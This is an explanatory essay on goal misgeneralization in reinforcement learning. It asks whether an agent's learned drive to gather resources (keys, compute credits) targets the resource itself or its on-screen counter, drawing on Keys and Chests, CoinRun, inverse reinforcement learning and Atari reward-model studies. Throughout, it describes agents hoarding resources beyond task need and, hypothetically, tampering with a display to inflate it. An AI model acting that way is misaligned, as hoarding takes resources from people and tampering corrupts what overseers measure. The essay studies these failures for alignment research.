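# Does a trained drive for resources attach to the measurement or to the resource when training never separates them?

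## The indicator, the resource and the learned drive

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a company's software, while the training code computes a number called the *reward signal*. The code then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers choose what the code rewards, but they have much less control over what the trained agent will pursue in situations that training did not cover. Agents sometimes keep seeking things that were only a means to reward during training, such as keys, money or computing time.

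An agent usually knows how much of a resource it has from a display, such as a balance on a screen. In a well-built training environment, the display always matches the resource. If an agent trained there comes to want more than its tasks need, it could want the resource itself or a high reading on the display, and an observer can't tell which as long as the two match. The difference starts to matter when they no longer match. An agent that wants a high reading has a reason to tamper with the display, whereas an agent that wants the resource has a reason to take it from other people.

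### The Keys and Chests experiment

A maze game gives a simple case of an agent gathering more than it needs. Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, and Koch, Langosco and colleagues built it and trained an agent on it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The maze contains keys and chests. The agent adds a key to its inventory by walking over it. When the agent has a key and reaches a chest, the chest opens and one key disappears from the inventory. During training, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys.

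The game is a modified version of Heist, one of the test games in the Procgen collection. A program generates the levels of these games, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Karl Cobbe and colleagues, 2019) describes how Heist shows all the keys that the player holds in the top right corner of the screen. The modified game kept this feature.

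The agent was a neural network that took the screen image as input and had two outputs. One was the *policy*, the learned mapping from observations to actions. The other was the *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The training code uses the value function to evaluate actions, not to choose them. The value function can end up tracking different features of the game than the policy does.

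The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. For the test, Koch and colleagues reversed the ratio and left the rules alone. A sensible player of the test levels would take one key per chest and ignore the rest. The trained agent instead went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them could never open anything. The extra keys earned no reward, and the detours to collect them lowered the agent's *return*, which training aimed to increase. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^*t*, and Koch and colleagues set γ to 0.999. A detour of 100 steps therefore reduces the value of every chest it delays by about a tenth. Koch and colleagues describe what the agent had learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

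Collecting keys is here a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most or all of training but not everywhere. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, although the training reward was correct. The definition requires competence in order to exclude agents that score badly because they can't navigate, such as one that blunders into walls. The key-collecting agent navigated the maze well, as did the agent in CoinRun, another game in the same study, which ran past the coin that training had rewarded it for reaching.

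A second implementation gave the same result. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the standard training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. At most three chests can be opened in either kind of level, so a smaller available reward cannot explain a low test score. When all or nearly all training levels had few keys, ordinary training produced agents that did well in such levels, but in levels with many keys they scored low on chests and high on a measure that rewards keys.

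Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. They do not assume that the network contains anything like a written objective. "Drive" likewise means a pattern in what an agent does across many situations, with no assumption about what in the network produces it.

### How a means comes to be sought for itself

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means, and a terminal goal is something it wants as an end in itself (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025). The rules of Keys and Chests make keys purely instrumental. How could training on those rules produce an agent that treats keys as an end?

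An agent that collects *K* keys in a level with *M* chests can open at most min(*K*, *M*) chests. In training, *K* was always smaller than *M*, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest. In the test, an extra key adds nothing once the agent holds enough keys for all the chests. A key is therefore worth having only if there is a chest left for it to open. That condition always held in training, so an agent that learned "a key is worth having" earned as much reward as one that learned "a key is worth having if there is a chest left for it".

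The rest of the answer lies in how training deals with delay. Say the agent picks up a key at step 40 and opens a chest with it at step 60. The reward arrives at step 60, yet the training code also has to strengthen the move at step 40 that made it possible. Koch and colleagues used a standard method, proximal policy optimization, which does this with the help of the value function. Its basic quantity is

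δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward for the current step, *V*(*s*) is the estimated future reward before the step and *V*(*s*′) the estimate after it. A positive δ makes the action more likely in future. Now imagine the agent early in training, when it still comes across keys mostly by luck. The value function might put its prospects at 2.0 just before it steps on a key and at 2.9 just after. The step itself earns no reward, but δ comes to 0.999 × 2.9 − 2.0, or about 0.9. Training strengthens the move towards the key almost as much as if the code had paid for keys directly. After many thousands of such updates the policy heads for keys when it sees them, and chests need play no part in that habit. Once training stops, so do the updates, and a test level full of useless keys does nothing to weaken the habit.

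Such a habit is also likely to form around keys because the agent encounters them so often. It must pick up a key before it can open a chest, so pickups happen at least as often as rewards and always earlier, and early in training the agent will pick up many keys that it never uses. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys partly because this proxy is less sparse than the intended goal while still correlated with it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the frequency of keys on its own. They compare the result to human evolution, which favoured people who were driven to eat high-calorie food when it was scarce, an appetite that has persisted even though such food is no longer scarce.

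If an agent keeps pursuing a means because training never included situations where it was worthless, then an agent that sometimes meets such situations should learn to leave the means alone. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, offers some evidence for this. It describes an agent that earns reward for apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. The agent can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact and is destroyed with it. The training code gave no reward for collecting shields. Agents trained only on short episodes, where monsters were always present, kept collecting shields when no monsters were left. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and generalized correctly.

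An agent may keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful without having an appetite for it, though. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarises its author's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, which studied an agent trained on the original Heist. In that game the player needs up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to get through the locks to a gem. The thesis tested the trained agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in about 93% of runs it fetched the blue key first. That looks more like a fixed order than a desire to own keys. The same doubt applies to Keys and Chests, because a policy of "first all the keys, then the remaining chests" would produce much of what Koch and colleagues saw. One could try to separate the two explanations by adding new keys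 for as long as the agent kept collecting them. However, an agent with a fixed order might also keep collecting forever, unless its order included only the keys present at the start.

Language models show a weaker form of the same attraction. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B a maze in text form and asked it to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model usually ignored the key, but it still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. In a maze with two equally short routes, it collected the key that lay on one of them 67% of the time, where indifference would give about half. Arghal and colleagues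 did not train the model on these mazes, so any attraction to the key may come from its training text, in which people seldom mention a key that opens nothing.

An agent that values the means to an end can do much worse than one that values the end itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* constructs a simple environment in which this mistake leads to very bad outcomes, but leaves open how often real environments are like that. The paper deals with a related problem, in which the fault lies in a learned reward function. In its example, an assistant watches Alice choose vegetables and has to work out whether she wants them for themselves or for something they bring her. If it gets this wrong, it has learned a faulty reward function, whereas in Keys and Chests the reward function was right and the policy was at fault.

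### The keys in the corner of the screen

Koch and colleagues also report that the agent occasionally started trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen, and kept trying for the rest of the episode while chests remained unopened. They do not say how often this happened. On a quick reading, the agent seems to have switched from pursuing keys to pursuing the display of keys.

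The simpler explanation is that the agent mistook the drawn keys for real ones. An agent that misidentifies an object can have an ordinary goal and apply it to the wrong thing. The drawn keys look like the keys in the maze, and a network that has learned to head for key-shaped patches of the image may well head for them wherever they are. The test levels would have made the mistake more likely. In training, chests were everywhere, so the agent could spend a key soon after finding it, and the corner probably seldom held many. In the test, surplus keys piled up there, and once the agent had emptied the maze of keys, the only key shapes left on the screen were in the corner. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports a similar mistake as a case of goal misgeneralization. An agent that plays the game Minecraft mistook a villager, one of the game's characters, for something else.

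Walking towards the corner is also not what one would expect from an agent that wanted the display to show more keys, because it doesn't add any. Picking up a key in the maze does add one, and the agent was already doing that. Throughout the experiment, the corner showed exactly the keys the agent held, so the agent never had to choose between having keys and seeing them displayed.

The agent needed the corner display to tell whether it held a key, because the network had no memory and saw only one frame at a time. Training therefore gave it some reason to respond to the drawn keys as information, and the experiment cannot show whether it also came to value them. If the game displayed the number of keys as a plain numeral, the display would no longer resemble the keys the agent collects. If an agent then gave up chests to increase that number, mistaking the display for collectible keys would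 not explain its behavior.

### Two candidate drives

A *resource* is what the agent can use or control, such as spendable money, allocated compute or a key that opens a lock. An *indicator* is a measurement or display of the amount of a resource. An *acquisitive drive* is a learned tendency to gain more of something even when it serves no further task. *Matched training* is training in which the indicator and the resource agree in every situation the agent meets. In Keys and Chests, the keys held were the resource, the drawn keys were the indicator, and the training was matched. The surplus keys are evidence of an acquisitive drive, subject to the doubt about a fixed order.

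A maze is poorly suited to taking the question further because its indicator resembles its resource. Consider instead an agent that runs data-processing jobs on a shared computer cluster. Each job uses compute credits, and the agent earns new credits by finishing jobs. The cluster's scheduler records how many credits the agent can spend, which is its allocation, *g*. The agent's screen shows a counter, *c*, which equals *g* throughout training. In the base case, the training code rewards finished jobs and gives no reward for credits, so credits are only a means to finishing jobs, as keys were to opening chests. After training, the engineers notice that the agent keeps accumulating credits on days when no jobs are waiting and none are due. This acquisitive drive could be for a high counter, *c*, or for a large allocation, *g*.

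Suppose a fault sets the counter to 100 and the allocation to 0. If the agent sees only the counter, its behaviour won't show which of the two it wants, because an agent that wants a large allocation will mistakenly believe it has 100 credits and act like one that wants a high counter. Now suppose the agent also tries to start a small job, and the scheduler refuses because the allocation is empty.

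An agent with a drive for the counter would have lost nothing it seeks. It would keep doing whatever raises the counter, and would care about the empty allocation only if it needed spendable credits to raise the counter later. An agent with a drive for the allocation would treat the 100 as a wrong reading. It would try to earn credits it could spend, or report the fault. It would also accept a repair that gave it 20 real credits and lowered the counter to 20, which the first agent would avoid if it could.

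To distinguish the two drives, a test has to exclude the allocation's ordinary usefulness. While jobs are waiting, any agent that intends to finish them needs a real allocation, so trying to refill *g* would not be evidence of an acquisitive drive. A better test is a final choice with no jobs left and nothing afterwards, when the counter *c* is at 100 and the allocation *g* is at 0. One button adds 50 to *c* only, and another adds 50 to *g* only. A drive for the counter favours the first button, and a drive for the allocation favours the second. A trained agent might put some weight on each, in which case its choice would also depend on how much each button offered.

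## Why matched training cannot tell the two drives apart

In matched training, the counter *c* and the allocation *g* always agree, so reward cannot reinforce one drive more than the other. The final choice between the two buttons distinguishes the drives because *c* and *g* differ by then.

### Equal returns and equal updates

The first case is a variant of the compute-credit example in which the training code rewards the agent directly for its credits, with one point per step for each credit it holds. Engineers could write this code to read either the counter or the scheduler's record. If the agent holds 20 credits, spends 5 to start a job and earns 12 by finishing it, both the counter and the record go from 20 to 15 to 27. Either version of the code therefore gives 20, 15 and 27 points.

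The same holds for a run of any length. If the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the difference between the two returns is

Σ γ^*t* *c*(*s*ₜ) − Σ γ^*t* *g*(*s*ₜ) = Σ γ^*t* [*c*(*s*ₜ) − *g*(*s*ₜ)] = 0,

because every bracket is zero.

Both versions of the code also train the network in the same way. If they start with the same initial network and the same random numbers, the two agents take the same first actions, see the same screens and receive the same rewards. The code computes its update from those observations, actions and rewards alone, so both networks change in the same way and are still identical when the next round begins. This repeats every round, so the final networks are identical too, and no test of the finished agent could reveal which version of the code produced it.

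The argument holds as long as *c* = *g* in every state the agent visits. It therefore covers every reward rule that gives the right number when *c* and *g* are equal, whatever it gives when they differ.

| What the code pays for | *c* = 27, *g* = 27 | *c* = 100, *g* = 0 | *c* = 0, *g* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the counter, *c* | 27 | 100 | 0 |
| the allocation, *g* | 27 | 0 | 100 |
| a mixture, 0.3*c* + 0.7*g* | 27 | 30 | 70 |
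| the smaller of *c* and *g* | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| *g* minus ten times the gap between them | 27 | −1,000 | −900 |

Some reward rules differ even where the counter and the allocation still agree. If no training run held more than 500 credits, a rule whose reward keeps growing with credits and a rule whose reward stops growing at 500 gave the same rewards throughout training.

A single test will not separate all these rules either. If the counter is at 100 and the allocation is at 0, an agent that wants the smaller of the two numbers to be high would press the button that adds 50 to the allocation. So would an agent with a drive for the allocation. Only the opposite fault, with the counter at 0 and the allocation at 100, would distinguish them, because the first agent would then press the button for the counter.

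In the base case, where only finished jobs earn reward, credits become attractive to the agent through the value function. A value function that rises with the counter and one that rises equally with the allocation give the same estimate in every state the agent visits. They therefore give the same error δ at every step, so the reward signal again favours neither drive. Here, though, the changes to the network can differ. A network might read the number off the screen, or it might infer its allocation from which jobs the scheduler accepts. These computations use different weights, which the same error can change in different ways. Something other than reward, such as how hard each quantity is to compute, can therefore make training more likely to produce one drive than the other.

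### Impossible, unreached or rare

How firmly *c* and *g* agree depends on how the engineers built the cluster. If they stored a single number, which the scheduler checks before each job and the screen displays, nothing the agent does can make *c* and *g* differ. They may instead have given the screen its own copy, in a file that the agent could edit but never opened during training. Or the copy may occasionally go stale, say in one episode out of ten thousand, so that the agent sees a few disagreements.

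Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a training level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, and *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the optimum for the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. Here the allocation is the intended goal and the counter is the proxy. When a single stored number serves as both, every level is non-distinguishing, since the two goals assign the same value to every policy. When the counter is an editable copy, the levels are distinguishing, because the best way to get a high counter is to edit the file. But an agent that never opened the file received exactly the rewards it would have received with a single number. Training can therefore be matched even when its levels are distinguishing, since the definition takes into account everything policies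 could do, while training responds only to what the agent did.

The stale copy makes the returns unequal, so a few updates carry information about which quantity the code rewards. These updates may be too few to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that stops slightly short of the optimum can produce a policy that pursues the proxy, if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough.

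An engineer who computed the correlation between *c* and *g* from the training logs would get exactly 1 for both the single number and the unopened file. To tell them apart, the engineer has to *intervene*, that is, set one quantity by hand and see whether the other follows. Where the screen has its own copy, raising the allocation from 20 to 50 changes the counter to 50 at the next refresh, because the cluster computes the display from the allocation, but typing 50 over the counter leaves the allocation at 20. The two quantities therefore still match after an intervention on the resource but not after one on the indicator, which is the intervention an agent with a drive for the counter would want to make. A correlation of 0.99 is not reassuring either, because the remaining 1% may be harmless noise or may contain every occasion on which the agent touched the display.

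### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Engineers who try to work out what a trained agent wants by watching it are doing *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why this has no unique answer. One is *representational unidentifiability*, in which different rewards lead to the same choices in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set only shifts and rescales the first. No behaviour can rule out a constant reward either, because a constant reward makes every action equally good.

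The counter and the allocation are a case of *experimental unidentifiability*, in which two reward functions both fit what the agent did in the environment at hand but would lead to different choices in another. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may be rewarded only at *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at a second square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls shows which is true. One new layout reveals that *y* is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4.

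An experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs few such layouts, because each one can offer the agent many separate choices. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Without new layouts, the error can be large. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used one environment still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. These results assume an agent that acts optimally for one fixed reward function, which a trained network may not do. They still explain why an environment in which *c* and *g* differ may help tell the two drives apart, while longer logs of matched behaviour do not.

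D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. One of their experiments used genetic scores that predict the pressure inside a person's eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which representatives they used, and fitted them to data from a mostly British group. The scores performed about equally well on other British participants. Performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in the British test was only weakly related to its rank in the non-British test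 (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). The choice of representatives affected how well a score worked on the non-British participants, but the British data could not show this.

The variation occurs even when nobody chooses different inputs. The same study trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

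Training can underspecify the drive and still produce the same one every time. If engineers trained fifty credit-gathering agents, all fifty might end up with a drive for the counter. The cause would then lie in the network or the training method, because the rewards did not favor the counter over the credits.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) quantify how far an agent's behaviour in training constrains its behaviour elsewhere. They consider an idealised agent whose causal model of the world correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, and which always picks the decision with the highest expected utility. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A helps 40% of patients and treatment B helps 60%. The hospital then wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug that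 holds their blood pressure at one fixed level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that reproduce the training data exactly. Under the first, A would help 20% of the new patients and B 80%, while under the second, A would help 80% and B 40%. An observer who has seen only the training data cannot know which model the AI has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for these patients.

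For utilities between 0 and 1, they derive the smallest margin by which the agent could prefer B to A under the new condition *z*:

P(*z* and success, given B) + P(*z* and failure, given A) − 1.

Both probabilities come from training. If the bound were positive, the agent would certainly prefer B. In the example it is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and swapping the treatments gives −0.8, so the observer can exclude neither choice. The formula counts only patients who had the fixed blood pressure during training. The rarer they were, the closer the bound comes to −1, where the observer can exclude nothing. Matched training is the extreme case, since a state with *c* = 100 and *g* = 0 never occurs in it.

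This assumes that the observer knows what the agent values. If the agent has internalised some other measure of success, Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can infer nothing about its choices without knowing how closely that measure tracked the intended one. Suppose the agent's measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does. The bounds then widen to −0.64 and −0.82. Watching the agent in several environments narrows them, and so does knowing the causes at work. The theorems concern only behaviour, so an engineer who examined the network's internals might do better.

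Matched training data leave the answer open, but data can also lead to a definite answer that is wrong. The 2026 conference version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses reward functions that a program learns from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour. People care about both what happens in a stretch and the prospects at its end, but the standard learning method assumes that they care only about what happens in it. The paper proves that with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward for a state equals that state's long-run value, apart from a constant. The learned function therefore rewards promising states as if they were good in themselves.

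The paper's three-state example shows how bad this can be. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through a stepping stone with reward −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and then returns to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward function gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1, the agent gets 1 per step by staying there, against about 0.21 for the round trip. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst average possible in this environment. In the credit example, people who prefer runs that end with plenty of credits could similarly teach a reward function to reward credits as such. If every run they compared was matched, it would still be open whether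 the function rewards *c* or *g*.

### Whether the drive has an object before the two diverge

An agent that has only ever encountered the counter and the allocation together may not want either one in particular, in which case there is no preference between them to discover.

Philosophers discuss a similar question about perception, called the *distality problem*. A snake reflects light, the light forms a snake-shaped image on the retina, and the image triggers a state in the brain. The problem is to explain why that state is about the snake and not about the image, which causes it just as regularly. The retinal image corresponds to the counter and the snake to the allocation.

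The best-known answers are *teleological*, meaning they start from the function that evolution or learning has given a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out a hard case from Fred Dretske. Certain sea bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. We could describe the bacteria's magnets as misrepresenting where the low-oxygen sediment is, or as correctly representing the local magnetic field. Evolution favoured them for tracking both, because they tracked the sediment by tracking the field. Dretske accepted that for such a simple creature there is no fact about which description is right.

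Dretske thought that a creature's internal state is more clearly about a thing in the world if the creature can detect that thing in several ways. If an animal can either see or hear a snake, the state that both routes trigger is not about the sight or the sound in particular. It could still be about "this sight or that sound", so Dretske added that the animal must be able to keep learning new signs of the snake, which leaves no fixed list for the state to be about. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, and the list is then complete. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* defends Dretske by arguing that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, not to any particular list. Loewer's objection applies earlier to a trained network, since its weights often stop changing when training ends.

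Ruth Millikan instead works out what a state represents by looking at the system that uses it. Flicking the tongue has fed frogs only when there was food in front of them, so the state that triggers the tongue represents frog food. On this account the agent's drive is for the allocation, since jobs ran only on spendable credits. One objection is that frogs also needed the light and the retinal image to feed, so these seem to be conditions of success too. The same objection applies to the reading on the screen, which was part of how the agent finished jobs.

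Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan concerns prediction. He imagines creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. The trait spread only because the climb keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that their inner state represents the absence of predators, yet the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted among the predators. Similarly, an agent whose credit-gathering spread through training because real credits were useful could pursue a high counter reading even with no real credits behind it.

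Karen Neander argues that a toad's perceptual state is about the worm it sees rather than the retinal image, because the image carries information about the worm while the worm carries none about the image. As Garson reports, Peter Schulte replied with imaginary insects that turn red when they eat potassium, hunted by toads that need potassium and snap only at red insects. Neander's rule makes the toad's state about the hidden potassium, although she held that perception represents only surface features. A similar problem arises with credits. The rule favours the allocation over the counter, but it may also favour the finished jobs over the allocation, because the allocation carries information about the jobs that earned it. And when the counter and the allocation agree perfectly, each is an equally good guide to the other, so the asymmetry has to come from what causes what.

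None of these answers is generally accepted. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories which rely on information alone pick the wrong point in the causal chain as the object represented. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes an apparent consensus that no proposed solution to the wider problem of indeterminate content is convincing.

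A drive is closer to a desire than to a perception. David Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect led past selection to favour it. On this view, the agent's drive may be for finished jobs rather than for either the resource or its measurement, since training favoured gathering credits for its effect on finished jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about people, who may want sex and not babies even if babies are what mattered for selection.

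Theories that look to history can also distinguish between agents that behave identically, which makes them less useful for predicting what an agent will do. Defenders of teleological theories generally accept that two physically identical creatures can differ in what their states are about. They could therefore assign different objects to the two identical networks, one trained by code that read the counter and the other by code that read the allocation, even though both would press the same button in every test.

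The alternative is to look at what the agent would do in cases it has not met. A seminar paper announced by the University of Oslo (2023) takes this approach to perception, offering a solution to the distality problem that relies on counterfactuals. A network with fixed weights already has definite dispositions. If it is shown a counter at 100, a refused job and the two buttons, it will press one of them, or each with some probability. In this sense a drive can have an object before the counter and the allocation diverge, even though the rewards did not determine that object and the training record does not show it. But a single choice is weak evidence, because the agent may have misread the situation and may choose differently under another kind of fault.

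The network's internal structure explains such dispositions, and it also shows when the question of what the drive is for has no answer. Suppose the network combines the counter, the record of finished jobs and any refusals into an estimate of what it can spend, and acts to raise that estimate. Its drive is then for the allocation, even while all these sources agree. Now suppose the network chooses its actions directly from the number on the screen, and nothing inside it would register an empty allocation. One could describe it as wanting the counter, or as wanting the allocation and trusting the counter completely. Both descriptions predict that it will chase a high reading, and nothing in the network makes one true and the other false.

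Different parts of an agent may also learn different goals. In the CoinRun game, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extends the earlier study of the key-collecting agent, Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested a trained agent in levels where it could pass through that wall. The policy kept moving the agent right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Moving right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin had always coincided in training, and the policy had learned the first while the value function had learned the second. A credit-gathering agent could likewise have a policy that pursues the allocation and a value function whose estimates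 rise with the counter. The policy alone would determine which button the agent pressed, but the value function would begin to reshape the policy if training resumed.

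## What the reward code reads and when the display updates

As long as the counter and the allocation are equal, reward code that reads one trains the same agent as code that reads the other. But few real displays are that exact. A display may refresh late, round its figures or contain errors, and the agent may not see it at all. These details can make one of the two quantities easier to learn from than the other, even if the display is right nearly all the time and an engineer might call the training matched.

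### From the allocation to the weights

When a job finishes on the cluster, the scheduler writes the new allocation, say 27 credits, into its record. Another program copies that figure to the counter on the agent's screen. The reward code reads one of these two figures and computes the reward from it, and the training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. The network processes the screen as input before it chooses an action. The reward usually isn't an input and only affects how the weights change.

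The training algorithm ignores how the code arrived at its number. Many developers train language-model agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, used it with eight attempts per task. Each attempt *i* gets an *advantage*,

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (*s* + 10⁻⁶),

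where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *R̄* is the group's average reward, *s* is the standard deviation, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

Suppose the reward is the number of credits held at the end, and four attempts end with 27, 20, 15 and 10. The average is 18 and the standard deviation about 7.3, so the advantages are 1.24, 0.28, −0.41 and −1.10. Now suppose the counter always shows ten credits too many. Code that reads the counter would give rewards of 37, 30, 25 and 20, but the advantages would be the same. They would also be the same, apart from a negligible effect of the tiny constant, if the counter counted in hundredths of a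 credit. With this method, the choice between *c* and *g* makes no difference even under a constant error or a change of units.

An engineer who finds that the reward code reads *g* learns how training would have rewarded the agent if the measurement and the resource had differed. If they never differed during training, the code is not evidence about what the agent wants.

### Late, noisy and rounded displays

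Say the counter always lags one step behind the allocation, and the code pays for credits at every step. The return from the counter is then

Σ γ^*t* *c*ₜ = *g*₀ + γ Σ γ^*t* *g*ₜ.

The agent cannot influence *g*₀, its starting allocation, so the same policy earns the most reward under both rules. The only exception is at the end of an episode, because a lagging counter never shows what the agent gained in the last step.

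A delay therefore hardly changes which behaviour is rewarded, but it changes what is on the screen when the reward arrives. If the allocation rises at step 60 and the counter follows at step 61, a network that has to predict the reward at step 60 can't use the rise in the counter and has to rely on something else, such as a message that the job has finished.

Random errors in the display have a different effect, which depends on whether the reward contains the same errors. If the counter is randomly off by a credit or two and the reward code reads the true allocation, the counter predicts the reward imperfectly. A network can then improve its prediction by also using other evidence, such as which jobs the scheduler accepted. If the code reads the faulty counter instead, the counter predicts the reward perfectly and the true allocation does not. The choice of variable therefore matters, at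 least for a network that predicts the current reward. A value function estimates future reward, so following the counter's errors helps it only if they last, as when the counter stays two credits too high all day rather than having a fresh error at every step.

Rounding can hide small gains. If each job earns 0.4 credits and the counter shows only whole credits, rounded down, code that reads the record gives a reward for every job, while code that reads the counter gives none until the third. Reward code often discards detail as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) limited the rewards in its Atari video games to the range from −1 to 1, as was standard. If engineers did this to the credit agent's gains, ten gains of one credit would produce ten times as much reward as a single gain of fifty. The agent might then learn to seek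 frequent increases rather than a high counter or a large allocation.

How often the code gives reward also matters. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to train language models to reason, in which a checking program gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for every step before it. Suppose the allocation over four steps is 20, 15, 27 and 27, and a lagging counter shows 20, 20, 15 and 27. Rewarding every step gives a total of 89 points if the code reads the allocation and 82 if it reads the counter, while rewarding only the last step gives 27 in both cases. A single reward at the end therefore doesn't reveal which quantity the code reads if the two agree by then.

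### The score display in Seaquest and Breakout

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed how much a delay of one step can matter in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They studied *reward models*, which are networks that learn to predict reward and can then replace hand-written reward code. They used two Atari games that show the score on the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots fish and enemy submarines.

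An expert policy played the games, and the reward model received the four latest frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. The model learned by regression to output the game's own reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. This is easier than learning from human judgments, which contain mistakes. To find out which parts of the image the model used, the researchers blurred one small region at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed.

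The prediction depended most on the region around the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. Michaud and colleagues traced the difference to timing. Seaquest updates the score at the same step as the reward, so a network given four consecutive frames only has to detect that the digits changed, not read them. Breakout updates the score one step after the reward, so when the model has to output 1, the display still shows the old score, and the best available clue is a ball close to the blocks and moving towards them. Over a whole game, both displays show the points correctly. The explanation is convincing, although the two games differ in many other ways. Delaying Seaquest's score by one step and training a new model would have tested it directly.

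Michaud and colleagues next removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model still output 0 and 1 at the right times, but the Seaquest model's output became very noisy. They then trained agents for 10 million steps, either on the game's true reward or on the output of a reward model that had learned with the score visible, and measured how many points the agents scored.

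| Game | Score display | Agent trained on true reward | Agent trained on reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Removing the display took away the Seaquest reward model's main clue, and agents trained on that model scored 24% lower. But agents trained on the true reward, without a reward model, scored 47% lower in the same game. In Breakout, removing the display left the reward model's output unchanged, yet the agents trained on it still scored 37% lower. Either the policies themselves used the display, or returns vary a lot between training runs, which is hard to judge because the table gives no error bars. We therefore can't tell from the returns how much harm the Seaquest model's reliance on the score did.

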